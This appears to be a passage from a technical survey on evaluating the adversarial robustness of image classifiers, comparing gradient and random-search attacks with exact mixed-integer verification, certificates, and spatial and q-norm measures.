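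Pan and colleagues also checked which images the two attacks break. On one CIFAR-10 network, constraint relaxation broke every image that AutoAttack broke and 18 more of the 10,000 test images. On another, it missed 5 images that AutoAttack broke but broke 15 that AutoAttack missed. Counting an image as broken if either attack breaks it would lower that network's robust accuracy from AutoAttack's 67.31% to 67.16%, slightly below the figure from either attack alone. The researchers then ran AutoAttack with 100 different random seeds on the 18 images it had missed on the first network. Ten survived all 100 runs, so bad luck can't explain those misses, and a tester who only repeated AutoAttack would have kept recording those images as robust.

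The leaderboard lists 68.06% as both the AutoAttack and the best known robust accuracy of a classifier that blends the outputs of two networks. Constraint relaxation lowers this to 67.35%. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* combined 17 attacks image by image and reached 67.07%, which is 0.99 points below AutoAttack. For the other nine CIFAR-10 classifiers in that experiment, the 17 attacks combined came only 0.07 to 0.18 points below AutoAttack.

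Many attacks end up within a fraction of a point of one another. The true figures may well be close to these results, but the agreement doesn't prove it, because nearly all of these attacks follow gradients and can miss the same adversarial examples. In the one-input example, every gradient attack starting from the original input would fail, making the input look robust. Agreement between attacks shows that more searching of the same kind won't gain much, but only an exact search can determine how many adversarial examples they all missed.

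Faster attacks also make it possible to test on far more images. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* ran the probability margin attack against five leading ImageNet classifiers on a million captioned pictures from the web. AutoAttack would have taken months, so the paper ran it on a sample of 10,000. The web pictures have no ImageNet labels, so the test counts a picture as robust if the attack fails to change the label the classifier first gave it. Robustness fell from above 59% on the usual ImageNet test images to below 19% on the web pictures, and the ranking of the five classifiers changed. Some of that drop probably reflects pictures that fit none of the 1,000 classes, for which the original label was little more than a guess. Even so, changing the test images moved the result by about 40 points, while the choice among the strongest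 attacks moves it by less than one.

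## Exact search, and how close heuristic attacks come to it

An exact search has to cover the whole perturbation set without visiting its members one by one. Many neural networks allow this because they are piecewise linear. Their only nonlinear parts are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Fixing the state of every unit turns the network into a linear function on one region of the perturbation set, and a computer can quickly find the lowest score there. But the number of combinations of states doubles with each additional unit.

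### A network as a mixed-integer program

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write the search as an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take one ReLU with input $h$ and output $r$. Suppose that $h$ stays between $l$ and $u$ while the attacker stays inside the perturbation set, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. A binary variable $a$ records whether the unit is on:

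$$r\ge 0,\qquad r\ge h,\qquad r\le u\,a,\qquad r\le h-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}$$

With $a=0$, the first and third constraints force $r=0$, and the second then requires $h\le 0$. With $a=1$, the second and fourth force $r=h$, and the first requires $h\ge 0$. Either way, $r=\max(0,h)$.

Everything else is already linear, since an ℓ∞ ball is a pair of limits on each pixel value and each layer of weights is a set of linear equations. The solver minimises the correct class's logit minus a wrong class's logit, once for each wrong class. If any minimum is negative, the input that produces it is an adversarial example, and if every minimum is positive, there are none in the ball. With a small change to the program, the solver can instead minimise the size of the perturbation, which gives the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example.

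A unit needs a binary variable only if it is unstable, meaning that it is on for some inputs in the perturbation set and off for others. Tight values of $l$ and $u$ therefore help the solver a lot, and Tjeng and colleagues put most of their effort into computing them. They start with fast interval arithmetic and use a slower method only on units that still look unstable.

### Branch and bound

The solver begins by letting each $a$ take any value from 0 to 1. This relaxed problem is an ordinary linear program. It allows everything the real network can do and some things it can't, so its minimum is never above the true one. If the relaxed minimum is positive, the input is robust and the search is over. If it is negative, the solver runs the real network at the minimising point and checks the label. If the label is right, the solver picks an unstable unit and splits the problem in two, with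 the unit off in one half and on in the other, as *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes. It then repeats the process on each half.

The solver finds an adversarial example for the previous section's one-input classifier without branching, although a gradient attack started from the original input failed. The input to the classifier's single ReLU lies between −0.125 and 0.075. The relaxed problem has its minimum of −0.25 at δ = −0.1. The real score there is also −0.25, so this δ gives an adversarial example.

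A slightly larger classifier shows how the method proves that there is none. Again let δ range from −0.1 to 0.1, and let the label be right while this score is positive:

$$s(\delta)=0.6-10\max(0,\delta)+20\max(0,\delta-0.05)$$

The relaxed minimum is −0.15 at δ = 0.05, but the real score there is 0.1, so the solver has neither a proof nor an adversarial example. It then splits the problem into two cases, with the first unit off or on. With the unit off, δ is at most 0 and the score is 0.6 throughout. With the unit on, the second term is exactly −10δ, and the lowest score is 0.1. The score is positive in both cases, so no permitted change flips the label.

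With $k$ unstable units there can be $2^k$ on/off combinations, but the solver rarely needs to check many of them. Tjeng and colleagues tested a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs that had undergone certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the loss. At ε = 0.1, only about 121 ReLUs per image were unstable, the median image needed no branching, and the average time was 3.5 seconds. A network with the same architecture, trained on images altered by PGD, had 546 unstable units per image and took 136 seconds. The way a network is trained can therefore affect solving time more than its size does.

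### Why no method is fast on every network

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance of an input is NP-complete. The result holds for every ℓp distance with $p>0$, including ℓ∞, and for targeted attacks. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" can be checked quickly given the right evidence, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Here the evidence is an adversarial example, which can be checked by running the classifier on it. The proof builds a ReLU network that computes a logical formula, so that finding an adversarial example amounts to finding values that make the formula true.

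Proving that no adversarial example exists is coNP-complete. Nobody knows a general form of short proof for such claims, which is why a certificate can take much longer to produce than an attack.

If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no exact method runs in polynomial time on every ReLU network. Under the same assumption, every polynomial-time attack must miss adversarial examples on some networks, because one that never missed would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. But the theorem doesn't identify those networks. Marro and Lombardi built the networks in their proof without asking how likely training is to produce similar ones, and even a large network can be easy to search exactly if it has few unstable units.

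Marro and Lombardi also proved that finding parameters that make a network robust, even at a single input, is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class that most theorists think is strictly harder than NP. The defender has to find one setting of the parameters that works against all perturbations, while the attacker needs just one perturbation. They suggest that this asymmetry explains why attackers keep breaking new defences. It may be part of the reason, but a more mundane one, described in the previous section, is that many of those defences had only been tested against badly tuned attacks.

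### What complete verifiers handle in 2026

Given enough time, a *complete verifier* always returns either an adversarial example or a proof that there is none. The best public evidence of what these programs can handle comes from an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight participating teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 13 tools, not all of them complete. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks. On larger ones it keeps the branching but replaces the linear programs with a looser bound that a graphics processor can compute for many subproblems at once. The runner-up was a verifier that its developers produced in two months with Anthropic's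 coding agent, Claude Code.

| Task in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Inputs to settle | Average time limit per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | about 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | about 100 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | about 100 seconds |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes |

These are the sizes that entrants attempted. A tool that runs out of time scores zero, with no penalty, so a network's presence on the list doesn't mean anyone settled every input. In 2026, exact search seems realistic for image classifiers with up to a few million parameters, if ε is small and training has kept most units stable. VGGNet16 is much larger, but its 18 inputs are too few to measure robust accuracy.

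The size of the perturbation set matters as much as the size of the network. *FocusBranch* (2026) is a complete verifier for ℓ0 attacks, which change a few pixels by any amount. It verified 99.8% of its candidate inputs when the attacker could change three pixels, 98.8% with four and 86.6% with five, mostly with a limit of 30 minutes per input. A 28-by-28 image has about 80 million sets of three pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that branch and bound also extends to smooth units such as sigmoids, given a suitable bound for them.

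Rounding also slightly limits how exact these searches are. Many verifiers model the network in real-number arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds at every step, so a score extremely close to zero can come out positive on one machine and negative on another. Ladner and colleagues therefore reran every reported adversarial example in one fixed software environment. They put those that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate category, which could not count as evidence against another tool's proof. Rounding affects only borderline inputs and should barely change a robust accuracy figure.

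### Certificates as the cheaper substitute

A tester who can't run a complete search can stop after the first relaxation. If the relaxed minimum is positive, the input is certified robust; otherwise, the test is inconclusive. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) explains this geometrically. The relaxation uses a larger convex set that contains every output an attacker could cause, so if no output in that set changes the label, the attacker can't change it either.

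Relaxations that take less computation give larger sets. In the two-unit example above, the true minimum is 0.1 and the linear relaxation gives −0.15. Interval arithmetic, which *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes as the option that takes the least computation, uses the worst value of each unit separately and gives −0.4. The input is robust, but neither relaxation can prove it. Other methods bound how fast the network's output can change, or add random noise to the input and give a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

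Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that are correctly labelled and have a certificate. It can't exceed true robust accuracy, so for any attack $A$,

$$R_{\text{cert}}\;\le\;R_{\text{true}}\;\le\;R_A$$

In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) present a network with a wide gap between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. The network has one hidden layer of 500 units and correctly classifies 95.8% of unaltered MNIST digits. Their certificate extends the formula for linear classifiers, in which an ℓ∞ attacker can lower the score by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Because a network's gradient varies with the input, they replace $\|w\|_1$ with an upper bound on the gradient's ℓ1 norm over the whole perturbation set. They compute this bound by solving a semidefinite program (a type of convex optimisation problem).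 At ε = 0.1, the certified accuracy is 65% and the accuracy under PGD is about 85%, so the true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere between the two.

The choice of certificate matters even more. On the same network, the linear relaxation certifies only 1% of inputs. On a network with the same architecture but trained for the linear relaxation, that relaxation certifies 74% and the semidefinite method 7%. Low certified accuracy may therefore mean only that the certificate doesn't suit the network. Tjeng and colleagues also found that, on small MNIST networks with ordinary training, the best certified ℓ∞ distance was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

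They also ran their complete verifier on Raghunathan and colleagues' network, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. It ran out of time on 16% of the 10,000 images, so it could only place robust accuracy between 69.19% and 85.64%. The semidefinite method had already certified 372 of the unsettled images. Combining the two methods' results raises the lower bound to 72.91%, which still leaves a gap of about 13 percentage points after hundreds of hours of exact search.

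The interval can be much narrower for networks whose training or later editing made them easier to certify. Tjeng and colleagues set 80% of the weights in the first layer and 25% in the second to zero, which lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.04 points and narrowed their interval from 16 points to 3. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), which tries several certificates in turn, the certificates showed that at most 12% of inputs were open to attack at ε = 0.1, and PGD broke 12% on one network and 10% on another.

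### How many adversarial examples gradient attacks miss

Tjeng and colleagues also compared PGD with exact search on 11 networks. The verifier finished on every test image for five networks. For the other six, it timed out on some images (as many as 16% for the semidefinite network), so their true robustness is known only to within a range.

| Network and training | ε | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Overestimate (points) |
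|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers, PGD | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 0.71 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 97.38% | 97.26–97.27% | 0.11–0.12 |
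| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 80.30% | 75.81–75.88% | 4.42–4.49 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, PGD | 0.1 | 95.90% | 92.79–95.79% | 0.11–3.11 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, semidefinite | 0.1 | 88.49% | 69.19–85.64% | 2.85–19.30 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 51.77% | 49.80–50.16% | 1.61–1.97 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.40–22.71% | 0.77–1.08 |

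On the five networks for which exact search settled every test image, PGD overestimates adversarial accuracy by 3.0 percentage points on average and by 9.76 at most. Among the four small networks with certified training, which share one architecture, the overestimate grows with ε. The misses are larger as a share of the images that PGD could have broken. At ε = 0.1, 2.49% of test images were correctly labelled but had an adversarial example, and PGD missed about one in nine of them. At ε = 0.4, 22.85% of test images were in this group, and PGD missed 43% of them.

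Part of this gap is probably due to a weak PGD attack. On the semidefinite network, PGD left 88.49% accuracy in the table, but Raghunathan and colleagues' PGD, with five restarts, left only about 85%. That is slightly lower than even the accuracy left by the complete verifier's adversarial examples when its time ran out. A modern ensemble like AutoAttack would presumably miss fewer adversarial examples, so the table describes a single gradient attack from 2017 rather than the best heuristic search available now.

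PGD fails mostly on images whose nearest adversarial example is almost ε away. If an adversarial example lies close to the original, PGD can usually reach one from a large part of the perturbation set, so a random start will probably succeed. If the nearest one is just inside ε, that part can be tiny. Tjeng and colleagues warn that a developer could exploit this by training a network whose nearest adversarial examples lie just inside ε.

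### Exact distances

The other two comparisons take the distance from the original input to the closest adversarial example an attack finds, and divide it by the distance to the closest one that exists. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, used the first 50 test images and two tiny MNIST networks, with 50 and 65 hidden units. Distances are ℓ2, and a ratio of 1.00 is perfect.

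| Attack | 50 units: average | 50 units: largest | 65 units: average | 65 units: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.03 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.45 |
| DeepFool | 1.12 | 1.61 | 1.14 | 1.60 |
| L-BFGS | 1.27 | 2.29 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| Croce and Hein's attack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even the best older attack on each network gave a distance noticeably above the optimum for about 30% of images. L-BFGS, an early optimisation-based attack, was the worst of the four on one network and the second best on the other, so a tester couldn't have chosen between the older attacks by reputation. Croce and Hein's own attack picks random linear regions of the network and solves each one exactly. It found the optimum on all 50 images for both networks, in about two seconds or less per image, while their implementation of the exact method took more than 1,000 seconds.

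Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger comparison on 18 networks with 1,922 to 79,510 parameters. They used three architectures for each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, trained each in three ways, and attacked about 2,250 images per dataset with seven methods. For every image, they took the nearest adversarial example that any method found and compared its ℓ∞ distance with the exact minimum computed by Tjeng and colleagues' verifier. The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours.

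| Attack | Average excess distance, MNIST | Average excess distance, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| One signed gradient step | 44% | 32% |
| DeepFool | 22% | 6% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 19% | 509% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 18% | 11% |
| PGD | 11% | 19% |
| Basic iterative method (a close relative of PGD) | 11% | 20% |
| Nearest result from all seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |

No single attack came within 10% of the exact minimum distance on MNIST, and one that did tolerably there failed badly on CIFAR-10. The nearest result from all seven attacks exceeded the minimum by a few percent on average, and by at most 8.8% on average for any one network. A version of the seven attacks that needed less computation, about eight hours on a desktop computer, did almost as well.

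The excess was also predictable. A straight line fitted to the attack's distances accounted for an average of more than 99% of the variation in the true distances. Marro and Lombardi therefore suggest correcting the attack's distance downwards. They fitted a cautious correction meant to leave 1% of inputs with a true distance below the corrected one. On images not used in the fit, the share was between 0.9% and 1.2%. The correction was impressively accurate, but fitting it requires exact distances for the same network, and a tester who has those has little need for it.

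The averages exclude images on which the verifier ran out of time before proving its answer optimal. These were about 12% of images for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10, but more than 40% for two of the CIFAR-10 networks. If images that are hard for the verifier are also hard for the attacks, which seems plausible, the true averages are somewhat higher.

A small error in distance can still cause a noticeable error in robust accuracy. An attack that overestimates every distance by 2.2% misses the inputs whose nearest adversarial example lies between about 0.978ε and ε, and the number of such inputs depends on the network. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) measured a CIFAR-10 network whose robust accuracy fell from 32% at ε = 4/255 to 8% at 8/255, or 6 points for each 1/255. If accuracy falls evenly over that range,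 the attack would overstate robust accuracy at 8/255 by about 1 point. The error would be larger if many inputs had their nearest adversarial example just inside ε. Risse and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in two networks, whose robust accuracy changed slope close to the ε used in training.

### Does agreement on small networks carry over to large ones?

An attack's success on tiny networks is only weak evidence that it will come close to the exact answer on larger ones. Croce and Hein provide the most direct evidence. Their attack was perfect on tiny networks with 50 hidden units, and they then tried it on networks with 1,024 to 10,240. Exact search was infeasible at that size, so they could only compare attacks with one another. Their attack still beat Carlini–Wagner on average in 16 of 18 cases, but it was no longer optimal. For one image on a ten-layer MNIST network, Carlini–Wagner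 found an adversarial example at 27% of the distance their attack found, so relying on their attack alone would have greatly overstated the network's robustness at that image. On another network, they reran their attack on the 79 images where it had done clearly worse than Carlini–Wagner, and its results were still improving after seven runs.

Networks that a verifier can solve are also unusual. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for architectures that were both tolerably accurate and solvable, and the resulting CIFAR-10 networks label only 32% to 56% of unaltered images correctly. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested has 107,496 ReLUs, but fewer than 2% were unstable, and it labels only 27% of unaltered images correctly. Practical classifiers tend to have many more unstable units, which create the bends where a gradient search can go wrong. Marro and Lombardi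 say that their results may not hold for other data or for defended models.

Nothing in these comparisons suggests that the error grows steadily with network size. Tjeng and colleagues' large convolutional network has ten times as many ReLUs as their small one, and PGD overestimated robust accuracy by less on the large network at ε = 0.1 but by more at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack is also close on the certified RobustBench entry, overestimating by at most 0.40 points, although that network too was trained to be easy to certify. Given the small-network results, it is reasonable to expect a varied set of strong attacks to come within a few points of the exact robust accuracy on a plain ReLU network. These results don't justify the same expectation for a large network with an unusual component, where the exact check isn't available and the attacks are most likely to miss the same adversarial examples.

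### Is the ranking right when the level is not?

An overestimate does no harm to a ranking if it is the same for every classifier. Write $o_f$ and $o_g$ for the overestimates of two classifiers $f$ and $g$ under the same attack. Then

$$R_A(f)-R_A(g)=\bigl(R_{\text{true}}(f)-R_{\text{true}}(g)\bigr)+(o_f-o_g)$$

so the order is wrong only if the overestimates differ by more than the true gap, in the direction that favours the weaker classifier.

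In Tjeng and colleagues' table, five of the MNIST networks were tested at ε = 0.1, and exact search confirms PGD's order for nine of the ten pairs. PGD separates the tenth pair, the two small convolutional networks, by 0.01 points, and the images that exact search did not settle leave their order undetermined. At ε = 0.3, PGD puts the large convolutional network 3.0 points ahead of the small one, but the true gap is only about 1.6 points.

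So the networks' order changed little where they were several points apart, but a lead of a point or two is much less reliable. The top networks on public rankings are often that close, and stronger attacks have already moved two networks out of first place on RobustBench.

The overestimates may also slightly favour adversarially trained networks. In Marro and Lombardi's results, for all six architectures, the excess distance was larger for the network trained on PGD's altered images than for the one trained ordinarily (8.8% against 4.5% in one case). This hardly matters in a comparison with an undefended network, which is usually much less robust, but it could change which of two similarly robust defences ranks higher.

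A tester can sometimes tell which of two classifiers is more robust without an exact search. If one classifier's certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack, the first is certainly more robust on those test inputs. For example, at ε = 0.1 the large convolutional network has a certified accuracy of 97.26% and the small certified network has an accuracy of 95.89% under PGD, so the large network is more robust even if PGD missed some adversarial examples.

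A robustness ranking holds only for the ε at which it was measured. Risse and colleagues used heuristic attacks to compare four robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks. At ε = 1/255, the network trained on adversarial examples from PGD was the most robust, 5 points ahead of one with certified training. At 8/255 it was last, 19 points behind that same network. Missed adversarial examples are unlikely to explain a 24-point swing, so the choice of ε can change a ranking far more than the choice between a good heuristic attack and an exact one. Risse and colleagues also checked 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences and found that 12 reported results for only one ε.

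## Random search, and measures between the average and the worst case

The simplest attacker draws $k$ random members of the perturbation set, runs the classifier on each, and submits the one with the highest loss. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) calls this attack *worst-of-k*. With $k=1$ it is ordinary random noise, and as $k$ grows it approaches a check of the whole set. The attacker needs only the classifier's outputs, without gradients or a solver, and chooses each draw without using earlier outputs.

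If a fraction $p$ of the set is adversarial, each draw misses with probability $1-p$, so

$$\Pr(\text{success})=1-(1-p)^k$$

Ten draws succeed 65% of the time when $p$ is 0.1. An even chance takes about $0.69/p$ draws, which is 690,000 when $p$ is one in a million. Over a whole test set, with $p_i$ for input $i$, the measured robust accuracy is on average

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k$$

The overestimate comes from inputs that have adversarial examples but whose $p_i$ is small compared with $1/k$.

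### Why random draws fail in many dimensions

The linear classifier from the first section has 100 inputs, a score of 0.49 and ε = 0.1. If an attacker changes every input by the full ε and picks each direction by tossing a coin, each change moves the score up or down by 0.01. The label flips only if at least 75 of the 100 changes are in the harmful direction. The probability of this is about $2.8\times10^{-7}$, so the attacker needs about 2.5 million draws for an even chance of flipping the label, whereas one signed gradient step always flips it.

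Coin tosses are also a fairly good random search method here. If the attacker instead draws each change uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, most changes fall well short of the limit, and the probability drops to roughly $5\times10^{-19}$. A figure from random search is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distribution of the draws.

Random changes mostly cancel out. Their typical total (one standard deviation) is $\sqrt{100}\times0.01=0.1$, compared with a worst-case shift of 1.0. With $d$ inputs of equal weight, the worst-case shift is $\sqrt d$ times the typical random one.

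Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, compare the smallest change that flips a label with the largest amount of random noise that rarely flips it, both measured in ℓ2 distance. They prove that for linear classifiers the second is larger by a factor proportional to $\sqrt d$, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the shortest path to the decision boundary, so only about $1/\sqrt d$ of the distance travelled is towards the boundary. In the linear example the boundary is 0.49 away, but an attacker moving in a random direction typically has to travel about 4.9 to reach it.

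Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary is nearly flat. They measure flatness by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary while touching it at a given point. The condition for a single random direction is severe, because the ball's radius must be more than $5d$ times the distance from the input to the boundary, or over 15,000 times for CIFAR-10. This is hard to check in thousands of dimensions. The paper shows two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers, which look almost flat except where several classes meet. The slices are some evidence of flatness, but a boundary could still bend sharply in directions they leave out.

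*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* compares gradient attacks on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with up to 700,000 random draws per image. With that many draws, random search has an even chance of finding an adversarial region that fills a millionth of the space sampled. It still fooled the network on far fewer images than the gradient attacks did, and matched them only when ε was large.

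### Searching a random subspace

Between pure noise and a full search is an attacker who picks a few directions at random and then optimises within them. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard call this the *semi-random* case. The attacker draws $m$ random directions and looks for the smallest label-changing perturbation that combines them. If $r^*$ is the smallest such perturbation in the whole space and $r_m$ the smallest in the subspace, then with high probability

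$$\|r_m\|_2\approx\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\|_2$$

With $m=1$ this is the $\sqrt d$ gap, and with $m=d$ the attacker searches the whole input space. The approximation is loose for very small $m$, but for linear classifiers it becomes tight once $m$ reaches a few hundred.

Because of the square root, an attacker who can search only 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation 10 times the minimum, not 100 times. If the minimum perturbation is invisible, one 10 times larger may be too. But if ε is fixed, this attacker breaks an input only if its nearest adversarial example is within about ε/10, and wrongly records other vulnerable inputs as robust.

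Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four networks, with 1,000 images for each. The average perturbation needed was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted size, even with $m$ as low as $d/100$. Individual images varied more, with a standard deviation of 6% to 34% at $m = d/100$. They estimated the distances in the full space and in the subspace with a heuristic similar to DeepFool, so the ratio compares two approximations. Errors in these estimates would distort the ratio only if they differed between the full space and the subspace.

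They also tried non-random directions, using a subspace built from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The subspace had about one dimension for every 228 in the image. Even an attacker restricted to it could find a combination of these words that was too faint to see but changed the label.

### When the perturbation set has only three dimensions

An attacker who may only rotate and shift an image chooses just three numbers, whatever the image's size. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width or height, or 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Checking every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts takes 775 runs of the classifier per image. A grid over every pixel value would be far too large to check.

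They compared this grid search with worst-of-10 and a gradient attack, which both need less computation. The gradient attack started from a random point and took 200 steps, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and the two shifts. The figures below are accuracies, and the grid column is the closest to true robust accuracy.

| Data and training | Unaltered | One random draw | Worst-of-10 | Gradient | Grid |
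|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 73.32% | 79.84% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, PGD (ℓ∞) | 98.65% | 88.02% | 51.18% | 81.23% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 20.13% | 62.69% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD (ℓ∞) | 80.21% | 58.33% | 19.38% | 33.24% | 6.02% |
| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts | 90.02% | 90.92% | 79.92% | 85.92% | 58.92% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 47.83% | 63.12% | 31.42% |
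| ImageNet, random rotations and shifts | 65.96% | 68.60% | 50.62% | 66.05% | 32.90% |

On these seven networks, worst-of-10 overestimated the grid figure by 13 to 50 percentage points, and the gradient attack overestimated it by 27 to 80. Both came within 3 points only on MNIST networks trained with random rotations and shifts, where there were few errors left to find. Worst-of-10 was the stronger attack on all 13 networks that Engstrom and colleagues tested, although the gradient attack had access to the classifier's parameters and used far more computation.

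The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was more accurate against 200 gradient steps than against a single random draw, and the last ImageNet network was slightly more accurate against them than on unaltered images. The perturbation set includes the unaltered image, so an attacker who included it among the points tried and kept the worst one could never leave accuracy higher than it was without an attack. Part of the gradient attack's failure is therefore avoidable, and several random starts would presumably have helped too.

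The larger problem is the shape of the loss. Engstrom and colleagues plotted it against angle and shift and found many low peaks, along with wide flat regions on MNIST, where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that fooled an image often formed several separate intervals. Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD runs in pixel space end at similar losses wherever they start, plausibly because a search with thousands of directions can usually find one that still increases the loss, while a search over one angle and two shifts has only three and gets stuck.

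Random search does much better here than in pixel space because adversarial rotations and shifts take up a noticeable share of the set, though that share varies a lot between images. A random transformation fools the ordinary CIFAR-10 network 39% of the time. If $p$ were 0.39 for every image, fewer than 1% of images would be classified correctly on all ten draws, but 20% were. Those are mostly images with only a few adversarial transformations. If only one point on the grid is adversarial, ten random grid points include it about 1.3% of the time. Even 775 random draws would find it only 63% of the time because some draws repeat others, whereas a grid search always finds it because it tries every point.

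These misses also change rankings. Under the gradient attack, the PGD-trained MNIST network looks slightly more robust than the ordinary one, at 81% against 80%, but the grid search leaves it with 1% and the ordinary network with 26%. Worst-of-10 ranks that pair correctly but puts the two CIFAR-10 networks trained by the same methods in the wrong order, by less than a percentage point.

Strictly speaking, the grid search is quasi-worst-case, since an adversarial angle could lie between two grid points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) tested this by refining the grid to 7,500 transformations for some of its experiments, and accuracy fell only slightly. Such a check is feasible in three dimensions, and the small drop is good evidence that few adversarial transformations remain to be found.

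Worst-of-10 is too weak to measure robustness but useful for training. When Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random transformations instead of on a single random transformation, accuracy under grid search rose from 59% to 69% on CIFAR-10 and from 33% to 53% on ImageNet. Training took about six times as long as usual.

### The q-norm of the loss

When random search misses an adversarial example, the miss is an error that more draws would make less likely. Some researchers prefer to ignore very rare failures deliberately, because they argue that such failures hardly matter unless someone is looking for them. More computation makes the resulting measurements more precise, but doesn't bring them closer to true robust accuracy.

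Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, put the average and the worst case on one scale. For random perturbations $\delta$ from a chosen distribution over the permitted changes, they compute

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[L(x+\delta,y)^q\right]\right)^{1/q}$$

At $q=1$ this is the average loss. Raising $q$ gives high losses more weight, and as $q$ goes to infinity the result approaches the highest loss in the set.

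With a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the formula reduces to $p^{1/q}$, which makes the effect of $q$ easiest to see. Rice and colleagues use a smooth loss, but the arithmetic is similar. In the linear example with random signs, $p$ is $2.8\times10^{-7}$, so the measure is 0.22 at $q=10$, 0.86 at $q=100$ and 0.985 at $q=1000$, while the worst-case loss is 1.

Plain random draws estimate this badly when $q$ is large, because a few points that the draws almost never hit dominate the average. Rice and colleagues therefore use a guided random walk:

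1. Start from a random perturbation, with an exponent $t$ of zero.
2. Raise $t$ in equal steps until it reaches $q$. At each step, move the perturbation at random but favour points in proportion to $L^t$, using gradients where they exist to propose the moves.
3. Record the loss after each step and take the geometric mean of all the recorded losses.

The table gives their results for three CIFAR-10 networks, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale. The last column is the average loss that PGD reached with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

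| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1000 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| PGD | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The network trained on random noise has the lowest loss at $q=1$ and $q=10$, and the PGD-trained network has the lowest from $q=100$ on. Reporting only the two extremes would show that the order changes, but not that it changes between $q=10$ and $q=100$.

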